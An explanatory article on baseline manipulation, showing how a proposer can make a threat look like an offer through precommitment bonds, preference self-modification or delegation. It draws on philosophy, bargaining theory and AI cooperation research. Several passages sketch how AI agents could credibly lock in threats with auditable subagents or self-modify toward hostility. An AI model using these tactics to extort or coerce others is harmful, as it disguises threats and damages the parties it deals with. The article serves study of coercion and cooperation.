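# Baseline manipulation: how a threat can be made to look like an offer

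## Threats, offers and the baseline between them

Baseline manipulation is a tactic in bargaining and coercion. Before making a demand, one party changes what the other can expect if there is no deal, so that the demand looks like an offer of help rather than a threat. The problem arises in the philosophy of coercion, bargaining theory and decision theory, and more recently in work on how AI systems might deal with one another.

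The vocabulary comes mostly from philosophers. A proposal is a statement by one party, the proposer, that it will do something to or for another party, the target, depending on how the target acts. As Scott Anderson acknowledges in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, people usually think of a proposal as something one may turn down, and a gunman's victim might not see the gunman's demand that way. A threat is a proposal to leave the target worse off than a baseline unless it complies, and an offer is a proposal to raise the target above the baseline if it complies. The baseline is the course of events with which one compares the proposal. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives much the same definitions and adds that nobody can classify a proposal as a threat without first identifying the hypothetical situation in which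 the target would have been better off.

The distinction between threats and offers doesn't apply to bare menaces. Someone who shouts "I'm going to kill you" may well mean it, but he isn't trying to get the target to do anything, so the target has nothing to comply with.

### One sentence, two readings

Conditional threats and ordinary offers have the same logical form. In both, a proposer P tells a target Q that P will bring about a consequence C if and only if Q does some action A. Anderson's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, is "Your money or your life", which a robber might say to a victim and a drug company might say, in effect, to a patient who will die without its product.

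Anderson sorts the two cases with a procedure adapted from earlier work by Michael Gorr and Mitchell Berman. Any "if and only if" contains two plain conditionals, one for each thing Q might do. The procedure takes the one whose outcome Q likes less and compares that outcome with the baseline. The robber's conditionals are "if you keep your valuables, I will harm you" and "if you hand them over, I won't". The passer-by likes the first outcome less, and people who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so the robber has made a threat. A travel agent tells a customer that she will get a holiday if she pays and no holiday if she doesn't. The customer likes the second outcome less, but people normally go without a free holiday, so the agent has made an offer. Proposals that combine a reward for complying with a punishment for refusing (philosophers call them "throffers") count as threats,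 since only the less-liked outcome is compared with the baseline.

Without a baseline, hard bargaining is difficult to tell from robbery. Anderson makes this point in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, where he imagines owning a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty* and asking an exorbitant price from a buyer who desperately wants it. One can truthfully say he is threatening to withhold the book unless the buyer pays. Accounts that look at the target's situation distinguish him from a gunman because a buyer who refuses still has everything he came in with. Anderson prefers to look at the coercer's powers, but he agrees that any account that starts from the target needs a baseline.

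### Alice, Bob and the button

Tobias Baumann, who writes about s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), gives a simple numerical example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and each values every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

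| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no demand and leaves the button alone | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Baumann points out that the payoffs have the same structure as a bargain over gains from trade. Compared with the row where Alice presses, payment leaves Alice $1,500 better off and Bob $9,000 better off, and the $1,000 price determines how they split that $10,500 gain.

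In the matching trade, Alice has $10,000 and no button, but owns a spare machine that is useless to her and would cost $500 to scrap. Bob has nothing, but could earn $10,000 with the machine. She asks $1,000 for it, payable out of what he earns. If Bob buys it, they end with $11,000 and $9,000. If he refuses and she scraps it, they end with $9,500 and zero. If he refuses and she gives it to him anyway, they end with $10,000 each. These outcomes exactly match the last three rows of the table, yet hardly anyone would say that Alice is extorting Bob. Only the first row differs, because if Alice had never approached Bob, she would have scrapped the machine and he would have had nothing.

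Stuart Armstrong draws the distinction as a decision tree in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The proposer first either lets the default happen or makes a threat. If it makes a threat, the target surrenders or resists. If the target resists, the proposer either carries out the threat or doesn't.

Armstrong then sets conditions on the payoffs. Surrender must be the proposer's best outcome, or the proposer would have no reason to start (Alice gets $11,000). Surrender must be worse for the target than the default ($9,000 against $10,000). Carrying out the threat must be worse for the proposer than backing down and worse than the default ($9,500 against $10,000). The proposal is extortion if carrying out the threat would also leave the target worse off than the default. Alice's proposal is extortion because Bob would end up with zero instead of $10,000.

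Armstrong uses "threat" more loosely than the philosophers do. In his sense, a haggler who is ready to walk away is making a threat, and both sides make many such threats in trade negotiations. His "extortion" corresponds to a threat as defined above. The machine case doesn't meet the condition for extortion, because if Bob refuses, he ends up exactly where he would have been anyway. Armstrong adds that the victim of extortion would much have preferred the proposer to be unable to make credible threats. Bob has no such reason to wish that Alice couldn't sell machines.

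Whether something counts as extortion doesn't depend on whether it is fair. People can extort others into treating them fairly, and Armstrong thinks that many of the civil rights movement's boycotts would count as extortion, depending on which default is chosen.

The $500 Alice would lose by pressing also makes her threat less believable. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, used a similar game, in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. He observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying one out usually leaves the threatener worse off. Once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by pressing and loses $500. If Bob is sure that she cares only about money and that nobody else is watching, he can refuse and keep his money.

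Baumann's definitions also depend on a default. Trade raises both parties above a "default option", and extortion threatens to push one of them below it. He admits that the notion is vague, and suggests that the default could be whatever the agent would have done if it were only maximizing its own utility. This gives the expected answer for Alice, since she would not spend $500 to burn Bob's money for nothing. It gives a stranger answer for a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. If a pure egoist would by default walk past, the law is technically extortion, though Baumann says one could also read it as trade.

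### What counts as normal

In real disputes, the parties often disagree about the default itself. In Armstrong's first example, the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that a country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. In a pay dispute, the union treats the company's long-standing policy of decent pay as the default, while the management of a firm in a declining industry treats it as staying profitable. Some negotiators try to change the default directly. They say that they have no objection themselves, but that their president is crazy, or that they may not be able to hold back the army once it arrives. They claim to be threatening nobody and to want only a concession that would help them contain what the others would do anyway.

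Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) set the terms in which philosophers still argue about threats and offers. His baseline is the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and Anderson notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that all three adjectives are ambiguous. "Expected", for example, can refer to a prediction, as when we expect rain, or to a moral demand, as when we expect guests to behave themselves. In Kiener's terms, the statistical baseline is what is predicted to happen, and the moral baseline is what would happen if people did what they ought to do.

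The predicted baseline and the moral baseline usually coincide. People who refuse to hand over their wallets don't usually get shot, and nobody ought to shoot them. The two baselines differ in Nozick's slave case. An owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave has done. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave now does A. This is an offer relative to the predicted baseline, because a slave who declines gets the beating he would have received anyway. It is a threat relative to the moral baseline, because the owner ought not to beat the slave or own him, and the beating would leave the slave far below that baseline.

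Nozick thinks the slave faces a threat because, where the moral and predictive baselines diverge, he uses whichever one the target prefers, and the slave prefers the moral one. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, compares the slave with another of Nozick's cases, an addict who regularly buys a dose for $20. One day the supplier demands a disagreeable task as well as the money. Morally, one may suppose, he should supply no drugs at all, so against the moral baseline the addict loses nothing by refusing. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, which is the predictive baseline, so by Nozick's rule the supplier is threatening him. Zimmerman thinks a moral baseline gives the wrong explanation of why coercion is wrong. Harry Frankfurt objected that a seller who merely raises his prices would count as making a threat, and proposed a "subtraction baseline" in place of the normal course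 of events.

Calling the beatings normal is somewhat odd, though. They are the expected course of events only because the owner has kept carrying them out. A purely predictive test therefore clears him by a standard that his own past conduct set.

The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) discusses another of Nozick's examples, a drowning man, which similarly depends on what people routinely do. A rescuer who names a price before helping is making a threat if people routinely rescue the drowning, and an offer if they routinely let them drown. The routine in this example could belong to a whole community, and any single rescuer may have had little say in it, whereas the slave owner has set the routine by himself.

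Zimmerman takes from Daniel Lyons the case of a dictator who wants his subjects to perform a series of disagreeable tasks. To get them to do so, he takes away all their civil rights, then gives them back a few at a time to those who do the work. If the work is less unpleasant than life without rights, each deal leaves them better off than they were just before it. Zimmerman accepts that the dictator and the slave owner are both making offers, but he calls the offers coercive, partly because each man actively keeps his target out of a situation the target would much prefer.

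Alice could try the same thing if Bob's $10,000 were renewed every year. Suppose she presses the button every January for ten years, at a total cost of $5,000. By the eleventh January, anyone would predict another press, so she can offer to leave the button alone for $1,000 and present this as a favour. Five years of payments would cover the $5,000 she spent.

### Why the label matters

If Bob met Alice only once and never faced anyone like her again, he might not care whether her proposal was a threat or an offer. He would weigh the $1,000 against the chance that she really presses the button. He needs the label when he chooses a policy. Baumann notes that giving in encourages others to extort the same target, so a $1,000 demand may really cost well over $1,000, whereas accepting a good bargain encourages people to offer more of them. A natural policy is therefore to refuse threats and accept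 trades. Bob would then turn Alice down over the button and buy the machine from her. If he refused every conditional proposal, he would forgo $9,000 on the machine, and if he accepted every one that beat the alternative, he could expect to face more threats.

It is unsettled whether the policy would deter Alice. Even for agents that can read each other's source code, Baumann finds it just as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to following through and the target gives in. Bob also can't adopt the policy unless he can tell a threat from an offer. The three outcomes that follow Alice's proposal are the same in both cases, so he has to go by the baseline. Armstrong repeats in a later post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, that there is little difference between extortion and trade offers apart from the "default point". If so, a proposer who faces a target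 with Bob's policy has a reason to shift the default before she makes her proposal.

Alice can manipulate the baseline in three ways. First, before she talks to Bob, she can bind herself to press the button, then charge him for an exception. In bargaining theory, this is an attempt to move the disagreement point, the payoffs that both sides receive if they reach no agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda* that powerful AIs might be able to make such commitments credible, for example by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Second, she can change her own preferences so that she would sincerely enjoy destroying Bob's money and wants $1,000 for giving up the pleasure. Third, she can build the harm into the situation, for example by rigging Bob's safe to burn on Friday and arriving on Thursday as the only person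 who knows how to stop it.

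## Committing in advance to the harmful act

A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police would want to call them anyway if the man stayed. If he says he will shoot, he would probably much rather not do it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) calls the first statement a "warning" and reserves "threat" for statements like the second.

A warning can help both sides, because the trespasser learns something true and may leave before anyone has to act. A threat has the credibility problem that Ellsberg described. Schelling's remedy is a precommitment, which he calls commitment. The threatener takes a step in advance that removes the option of backing down or makes it worse than going ahead.

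Making a credible threat therefore involves two acts, committing and announcing. Often the commitment comes first. Schelling writes in a footnote that the commitment then changes the threatener's true incentives, and the later announcement is "in effect, a 'warning.'" A proposer who has committed beforehand can describe her incentives honestly and still get what a threat would have got her.

### Alice's bond

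Suppose Alice deposits $600 with an escrow agent. She loses the money if Bob refuses to pay her $1,000 and she then doesn't press the button. Otherwise, she gets it back.

| Once Bob has refused | No bond | $400 bond | $600 bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing costs Alice | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Backing down costs Alice | $0 | $400 | $600 |
| Alice prefers to | back down | back down | press |

"I would press it anyway" is false at noon but true by one o'clock, after Alice has posted the bond. The bond must exceed the $500 she loses by pressing. Schelling makes the general point that a penalty below some minimum size does not commit the threatener and is only a loss she would impose on herself. A large enough bond costs Alice nothing if Bob pays. If he refuses, she presses, recovers her deposit and ends up $500 worse off than if she had left him alone.

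Under these terms, though, Bob is in danger only because Alice makes a demand. If she posted the bond and never spoke to him, he would have nothing to refuse, and both would keep their $10,000. Alice can fix this by rewording the bond so that she forfeits the $600 on Friday unless she has either pressed the button or received $1,000 from Bob. Then, if neither of them says anything all week, she will press the button, because pressing costs her $500 and forfeiting the bond costs her $600.

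Without a proposal, Bob can now expect to end up with nothing, as in the case of the spare machine. Paying $1,000 leaves him with $9,000. If the baseline is what anyone would predict on Thursday, Alice is making him an offer. Baumann's suggested default gives the same result, since a purely selfish Alice would now press. Her proposal counts as a threat only if the baseline is how things stood before she posted the bond.

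Schelling describes a similar manoeuvre in a house sale, using numbers from the game theorists von Neumann and Morgenstern. One buyer would pay at most 15 for the house and a rival would pay up to 25. The first buyer binds himself to buy the house at 20 and then keep it or destroy it, unless the rival gives him a large fraction of the difference between 20 and the price she ends up paying. This in effect raises his true top price, and she may find it worthwhile to pay him to step aside. Someone with no use for a house could do the same by committing himself to pay up to 22. Schelling remarks that this man would be a more credible buyer than a sincere one if other people can verify a commitment but not how much anyone wants a house.

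### The employer who will close the plant

Nozick discusses an employer who announces before a union election that he will close the business if the union wins. For Nozick, the employer's reasons determine whether this is a threat or a warning. The lecture handout *Coercion* sets out four versions of the story.

| The employer's preference if the union wins | Why he speaks | Classification |
|---|---|---|
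| He would rather stay open, but commits himself to closing | To deter a vote for the union | Threat |
| He doesn't care either way | To deter a vote for the union | Threat |
| He would rather close | To deter a vote for the union | Disputed, perhaps a warning |
| He would rather close | Only to inform the workers | Warning |

The handout explains the disputed case with a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail, hoping to make him work. She hasn't decided to fail him in order to make laziness less attractive, since he would fail anyway. Nozick's intuition is that she is warning him, because her announcement is meant to deter but the act of failing him isn't. The handout acknowledges that critics may find this view unstable when the announcement is meant to influence someone's behaviour.

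Until she posted the bond, Alice resembled the employer who would rather stay open. By the time she speaks to Bob, she resembles the employer who would rather close, because she now prefers pressing the button to backing down. Nozick's condition for a threat is that part of the proposer's reason for deciding on the harmful act is that it makes refusal worse for the target. Alice meets this condition if we consider why she posted the bond and not just why she would press the button now, since the bond's only purpose was to make refusal worse for Bob. Schelling's footnote is compatible with this, since he describes the commitment as "the first act in the process of threatening".

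An employer could make his motive much harder to read by signing a reduced-rent lease that ends automatically if his workers unionise. He may have wanted the low rent, the clause, or both. US labour law faces a version of this problem. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, the National Labor Relations Board lacks a definition of coercion and relies on shortcuts instead. One shortcut treats threats about things the speaker controls as coercive and treats predictions differently. If the test were only what the employer controls when he speaks, the lease would turn his threat into a prediction.

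### What the shift is worth

Alice's demand for $1,000 was arbitrary. Once she is certain to press, Bob is better off paying any sum below $10,000. Bargaining theory gives one estimate of what sum they might settle on.

John Nash's bargaining solution starts from the disagreement point and picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over it. When the parties can transfer money freely and value every dollar equally, the product is largest when the gains are equal. Let *T* be the total they can share, *a* the amount Alice would have without an agreement, and *b* the amount Bob would have. Each takes his or her disagreement payoff plus half of whatever is left:

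Alice's share = *a* + (*T* − *a* − *b*)/2 = (*T* + *a* − *b*)/2

In this version the disagreement point is given. In 1953 Nash published a model in which the parties choose it. Each side first commits to an action it will take if the talks fail, and then they bargain. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes the resulting "threat point" as the equilibrium of a game in which players choose their disagreement actions to improve their bargaining positions.

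The total for Alice and Bob is $20,000. Alice can commit in advance to pressing the button if there is no deal. Bob has no button, so his only disagreement action is to do nothing.

| | Without agreement, Alice has | Without agreement, Bob has | Alice's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice does not bind herself | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice binds herself to press | $9,500 | $0 | $14,750 | $5,250 |

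Bob pays Alice $4,750, and she doesn't carry out the harmful act. Her gain is half the difference between the harm the act would do to Bob and what it would cost her, or ($10,000 − $500)/2. She would gain from committing in advance to any act that would harm Bob more than it would cost her.

Because *T* is fixed, the shares depend only on the difference between *a* and *b*. Alice wants that difference to be as large as possible and Bob wants it to be as small as possible, so their interests are directly opposed when they choose disagreement actions, even though both benefit from the bargaining that follows. If Bob had a button like Alice's and both committed to pressing, each would have nothing without a deal, and they would again split the money evenly. Neither would gain from the commitment, but if only one of them made it, the other would get $5,250.

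Schelling rejected the idea that a threat works only if it hurts the target more than the threatener. For example, the driver of a new car can threaten to smash into an old one. Suppose a worse button would cost Alice $9,000 to press and Bob only $2,000. In Nash's model, she would be foolish to commit herself to pressing it, because her share would fall to ($20,000 + $1,000 − $8,000)/2, or $6,500. But if she posts a bond of more than $9,000 and demands $1,000 not to press the button, Bob should pay, since he would otherwise lose $2,000.

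The results differ because Alice commits to different things. Schelling points out that a threatener in Nash's model doesn't insist on any particular outcome. She is bound to press the button only if there is no agreement, so accepting any deal releases her, and her commitment only shifts the "zero point" from which the two sides bargain. Alice gets $4,750 when she can commit to pressing the button but not to a price. If she could also commit to a price, she could use her original button to demand $9,900, and Bob would still do better by paying.

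Treutlein studies cooperation between agents in parts of the universe too far apart to affect one another. Each agent takes its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. The agents never negotiate, so it is unclear what "no agreement" would mean for them. One candidate for the disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no party could do better by changing only its own action. Another is the threat point, and Treutlein shows that bargaining from it can leave a party worse off than it would be in a Nash equilibrium.

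If Alice and Bob never bargained, Alice would do best to leave the button alone and both would keep $10,000, so the opportunity to reach an agreement costs Bob $4,750. Using the equilibrium without bargaining as the baseline would protect him, but Treutlein finds that this also has a problem when there are three or more parties. Cooperation between two of them can leave a third worse off than if nobody cooperated, and sometimes no stable agreement improves on the equilibrium for everyone.

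### Carrying out a threat that has failed

Alice might hope to do without the escrow agent and simply resolve to press. The philosopher David Gauthier argued, in papers on deterrence, that resolve could be enough. He reasoned that if making the threat was rational given the odds at the time, carrying it out after it failed was rational too. He retracted this argument in *Assure and Threaten* (1994).

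He imagines two farms on one lane, with the neighbour's farm slightly further from the public road. The farmers have always maintained the shared stretch together. Now the neighbour plans to stop, expecting the nearer farmer to look after it alone because he needs it. The nearer farmer threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If the neighbour stops anyway, the nearer farmer can carry out his threat and have no usable lane, or do all the work himself, which he prefers. Carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than backing down or never having made it.

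For Gauthier, the important comparison is with never having made the threat, because it separates threats from promises of help, which he calls assurances. Suppose the farmer gets help with his harvest by assuring his neighbour that he will help in return. Once his own crops are in, returning the favour takes work and gains him nothing. But even if he keeps his word, he is better off than if he had never given it and had harvested alone, and Gauthier thinks this makes keeping it rational. Carrying out a failed threat can't be defended this way. And someone who foresees that she will have no good reason to carry out a threat can't sincerely intend to, so she can't sincerely make it.

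Gauthier earlier held that an agent should carry out a failed threat if the odds had favoured making it. He now replies that the agent has learned from the failure that threatening was not, after all, the best thing she could have done. She would be ignoring this if she carried out the threat.

Gauthier makes an exception for policies. A firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than without the policy. If Alice threatens ten people like Bob and nine of them pay, she collects $9,000. Pressing the button on the tenth costs her $500 and leaves her $8,500 ahead, so on his account she can rationally press. But if pressing cost her $10,000, one refusal would wipe out the policy's earnings, and she could not rationally carry out the threat or sincerely make it. Gauthier calls such threats "apocalyptic". He also suspects that threats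 might never be rational among fully rational people, who might adopt a policy of resisting them.

People who make threats sometimes lose their resolve. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the time came to carry them out.

Gauthier's argument doesn't affect the bond, however, because it concerns an agent who has only her own intentions to hold her to the threat. With $600 at stake, pressing is cheaper for Alice once Bob has refused, so she needs no special theory of rationality to do it. If anything, Gauthier has explained why she would use an escrow agent.

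If Bob refuses, Alice and the escrow agent both have a reason to cancel the bond. Pressing the button would cost Alice $500, and the agent would then return her deposit and keep nothing, so both would be better off if she paid the agent $100 to release her. If Bob expects them to make that deal, the bond gives him no added reason to fear the button. Alice therefore needs an agent who can't renegotiate or who would lose more than they gained by doing so. Schelling's examples include an agent whose salary or business reputation depends on carrying out the threat, and an insurance company, which can threaten a lawsuit more believably than a private motorist because it has future accident claims to consider.

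### Making the commitment visible

A commitment that the target doesn't know about is useless to the proposer and dangerous to both sides. If Bob hasn't heard of the bond, he refuses, Alice presses, and together they lose $10,500. For the commitment to work, Bob has to learn of it and believe it before he answers.

Schelling compares commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that one party may lose the ability to prevent an accident before the other does. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop leaves the other driver with the last chance to prevent a crash, and she must give way if she realises what has happened. The proposer wants the target to know that they are in the second driver's position.

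A threatener can commit in advance in many ways. A union leader can publicly stake his reputation on a wage demand. A government can station a few troops where they have no escape. Schelling also mentions giving the power to punish to sadists, who will want to use it. This is close to changing one's own preferences. A mechanism that acts automatically would remove the need for a human agent.

The same need for visibility gives targets some defences. A target who can't receive messages is hard to threaten, and so is one who visibly can't comply. Schelling cites trucks with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm and lock. He also notes that a police officer can write a car's licence number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to the driver, so that the officer has nothing left to concede by the time the driver can threaten him.

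AI agents might find it easier to show that they are committed. The Center on Long-Term Risk envisages auditable subagents, which an AI in Alice's position could use in place of the bond. She could write a small program that presses the button on Friday unless $1,000 has arrived, and let Bob inspect it. She would then have no escrow agent to make a late deal with. Bob would still have to make sure that she couldn't recall the program and that the one he inspected was the one actually running.

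### When both sides commit

Bob can use the same tactic. If he binds himself never to pay, and Alice learns of it in time, she can gain nothing by committing to press. Schelling notes that threatening a target who is already committed can only make the mutual damage certain.

But Bob needs a larger penalty than Alice. If she is certain to press unless he pays, he saves $9,000 by paying her $1,000, so only a penalty of more than $9,000 would hold him to a refusal. Alice needs just over $500. Schelling works through a game with this structure, in which only one size of penalty is available. If that penalty were $5,000, only Alice could bind herself. If it were $10,000, either could, and whoever did so first would win.

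The danger is that each commits before seeing what the other has done. Suppose Alice can't tell whether Bob has already bound himself to refuse. Binding herself gains her $1,000 if he hasn't and costs her $500 if he has, so on average she profits if the chance that he has is below two-thirds. If she demands $4,750, that threshold rises to about 90 per cent. She could therefore rationally bind herself even while expecting Bob to lose everything as a result.

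The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how the same accident could happen between two AIs. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, but the other can verify this only after a delay. Both may lock in the demand during that delay, leaving demands that total 120 per cent. Commitments that depend on each other might avoid this. For example, an AI could commit to cooperate if and only if the other has committed to the same strategy, though each would need to be able to check the other's commitment.

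Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies two parties who face this choice repeatedly. In every period they divide a surplus of fixed size. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a share of at least half. If only one commits, she gets the share she demanded. If both commit and their demands add up to more than the whole, they both lose that period's surplus. If both stay flexible, they divide it according to the status quo.

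When the players can't influence the status quo, they never commit to demanding less than everything. A player gains nothing by paying to commit to a share no larger than the status quo already provides. Once both sides have ruled out such modest demands, a player does better by choosing at random between demanding everything and staying flexible than by committing to anything in between.

Pei then lets the last successful division become the next period's status quo. He proves that if the players are patient and committing lowers their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period, even though a large share won once can become the starting point for years of later bargaining. A player who demands everything will nearly always run into the other's commitment to half, and both will get nothing that period. A player who stays flexible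 avoids the small loss from committing, but if the other demands everything, the flexible player loses this period's share and a good precedent for later periods. To keep the temptations to be greedy and to stay flexible in balance, each player has to mix a few greedy demands and a few flexible periods in with the fair demands.

This proves that such equilibria exist, but the model also has wasteful ones. In one of them, once a player's status quo share has reached the whole surplus, both players demand everything almost every time and keep destroying the surplus. Pei's players also have equal powers and can destroy only the surplus they are trying to divide. If Alice came back every year, Bob would have the same reason as Pei's players to avoid setting a bad precedent. But his loss from a failed negotiation would be twenty times hers, so he might not be able to hold out for equal terms.

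## Changing one's own preferences

If Alice commits herself with a bond, Bob may find the deposit, the escrow agent and the penalty for backing down. He can then infer that she would rather not press the button, since otherwise she wouldn't have needed the bond. Alice can avoid leaving this evidence by changing her preferences so that she wants to press the button. She then needs no outside penalty that Bob could discover.

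In 2010, members of an online forum were trying to define what people mean by "blackmail". One of them proposed asking what the other party would do if it thought the target couldn't respond to incentives. The same commenter then noticed that this test would give opponents a reason to make themselves sadistic, "so that their threats can look like offers", though one could still ask why they had changed. Deliberately changing one's own preferences or decision procedure in this way is called self-modification.

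### Six cents on the dollar

Suppose Alice comes to value each dollar Bob loses at 6 cents. Destroying his $10,000 now gives her $600 worth of satisfaction and still costs her $500.

| What happens | Bob's money | Alice's money | Alice's satisfaction | Total value to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves the button alone | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Alice presses | $0 | $9,500 | $600 | $10,100 |
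| Bob pays $1,000 and Alice refrains | $9,000 | $11,000 | $60 | $11,060 |

Alice now prefers pressing the button to leaving it alone by $100, even if she has no demand in mind. If Bob pays her between about $94 and $10,000 not to press, both are better off than if she presses. The minimum is below $100 because she also enjoys Bob's loss of the payment. Anyone who looks only at their current preferences will call her proposal an offer. Baumann's suggested default, in which each agent maximises its own utility, also makes it an offer, because Alice has changed what her utility consists of. When she tells Bob what she will do, her statement is what Schelling calls a warning.

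The change must be large enough that she values Bob's losses at more than 5 cents on the dollar. At 4 cents, pressing would bring her $400 of satisfaction at a cost of $500, so she would still back down.

Alice's new preference also makes her a tougher bargainer than the bond did. When she had bound herself to press, she still stood to lose $500 if the talks failed, and Bob would pay $4,750 under Nash's bargaining solution. Now she would be content for the talks to fail, and he would pay about $5,050.

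Bob also can't hope for a late deal to cancel the threat, as he could with the bond. After changing her preferences, Alice could perhaps restore the old ones, but then she wouldn't press the button, which by her new preferences is $100 worse than pressing it.

### What the change costs Alice

Before the change, Alice cares only about money, and by that standard she is taking a risk. If Bob refuses, can't raise the money or never hears the demand, she will press and lose $500.

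The reworded bond carried the same risk, but it covered only one button and expired on Friday. Alice's new preference is permanent, and she will also take any other opportunity to hurt Bob that costs her less than 6 cents per dollar of damage. Her earlier self would have considered all of this a waste of money.

Even after Bob pays her $1,000, she would still press the button, because he has $9,000 left and pressing it would give her $540 of satisfaction for $500. Unlike the bond, her new preference doesn't lapse when he pays, so Bob has no reason to pay unless she can guarantee that she won't press the button, perhaps by handing it over. She could also solve the problem by demanding more than about $1,670, which would leave him with too little for the button to be worth pressing.

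### Conditional and feigned hostility

A narrower change would avoid some of these drawbacks. Alice could change her preferences so that she enjoys Bob's losses only when he has refused one of her demands. But Bob would then be in danger only because of the demand, as he was under her first bond, and her proposal would look like a threat again.

To make the threat look like an offer, she has to be ready to press without having said anything. She could come to enjoy Bob's losses only until he has paid her $1,000, which would also make it safe for him to pay. But a dislike that ends when she receives exactly $1,000 is almost as suspicious as an escrow account. A belief that Bob deserves to suffer would look more natural. The forum post *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, including preferences that depend on the victim seeming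 to deserve it. The definition excludes behaviour that looks sadistic but has another explanation.

Alice could also fake her hostility, then back down and keep her $500 if Bob refused. But Bob knows this too, so he has good reason to doubt her when she says she would enjoy ruining him. To be believed, Alice might have to press the button now and then. Each time would cost her $500 and harm the victim as much as if her hostility were real.

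Or she could keep her preferences and give the button to Carol, who has disliked Bob for years and really does value his losses at 6 cents. Carol would pay the $500 cost of pressing it and consider that worthwhile. Alice could charge her for the button or take a share of whatever Bob pays. Unlike Alice with her bond, neither of them would want to back out if Bob refused.

### Managers who don't maximise profit

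Economists have a theory of this kind of delegation, developed for ordinary business competition. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analyse two firms whose owners care only about profit. Each owner first writes a contract that rewards the manager for a weighted mixture of profit and sales revenue:

Manager's objective = α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

The managers then learn each other's contracts and the state of costs and demand, and choose how much to produce. If α is 1, the manager maximises profit. If α is lower, he gives less weight to costs and produces more. The rival manager sees that this will push the price down and cuts his own output, which raises the first owner's profit.

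For example, suppose the market price in dollars is 100 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs $40 to make. Fershtman and Judd's formulas then give these results:

| Contracts | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers maximise profit | 20 and 20 | $60 | $400 | $400 |
| Only owner 1 rewards sales (α = 0.625) | 30 and 15 | $55 | $450 | $225 |
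| Both owners reward sales (α = 0.7) | 24 and 24 | $52 | $288 | $288 |

The second manager does worse without making a mistake, because his rival really does want to sell more and cutting output is his best response. Bob is in much the same position when he pays a sincerely hostile Alice. If both owners distort their managers' incentives, both earn less than if neither had, but an owner who alone went back to rewarding only profit would earn even less, $256.

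The best distortion depends on how the other side reacts, and it isn't always aggressive. When the firms sell differentiated products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that each owner wants a manager who keeps prices high. The rival responds by raising its prices too, and both firms earn more. The incentive to distort also weakens as the number of competing firms grows.

The model requires some uncertainty about costs or demand. If owners knew both exactly, each could order a fixed level of output, and a manager under such orders wouldn't respond to the rival manager's incentives. The rival owner would then gain nothing by distorting those incentives. This suggests that targets might protect themselves by changing how they make decisions.

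### Why a small bias can pay

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, show that the advantage also arises outside oligopolies. In their model, each player maximises a perceived payoff, the real payoff plus a bias. A spiteful player's bias subtracts some fraction of the other player's payoff, and an altruist's adds one. Players see each other's biases and choose from a continuous range of actions.

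A slight bias in a player's preferences affects her real payoff in two ways. It moves her own action slightly away from the best one, which barely lowers her payoff because payoffs are nearly flat around an optimum. It also changes what the other player does, and in almost every such game this effect is not negligible. A small bias in one direction therefore raises her payoff, while a small bias in the other lowers it. Either spite or altruism can be the helpful bias, depending on the game.

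In the model, types with higher real payoffs become more common over time, through inheritance or imitation. The population never settles down to players who simply maximise their real payoffs. A spiteful preference can therefore spread without anyone having chosen it, though the theorem doesn't show that evolution favours spite in particular.

The theorem doesn't cover Alice's button, because she can only press it or leave it alone. Valuing Bob's losses at 1 cent wouldn't change what either of them does, but valuing them at 6 cents would. Heifetz and colleagues acknowledge that games with finitely many actions need a different analysis.

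### Whether others can see the preference

If Bob can't observe that Alice's preferences have changed, he won't respond to the change, and it will only lower her real payoff. According to Heifetz and colleagues, the economists Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that evolution can sustain players who maximise their real payoffs when nobody can observe anyone's preferences, but that such players may not survive when preferences are visible. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated. Dekel and his co-authors found that when preferences are visible in this game, a population of players who defect because they maximise their real payoffs is not stable.

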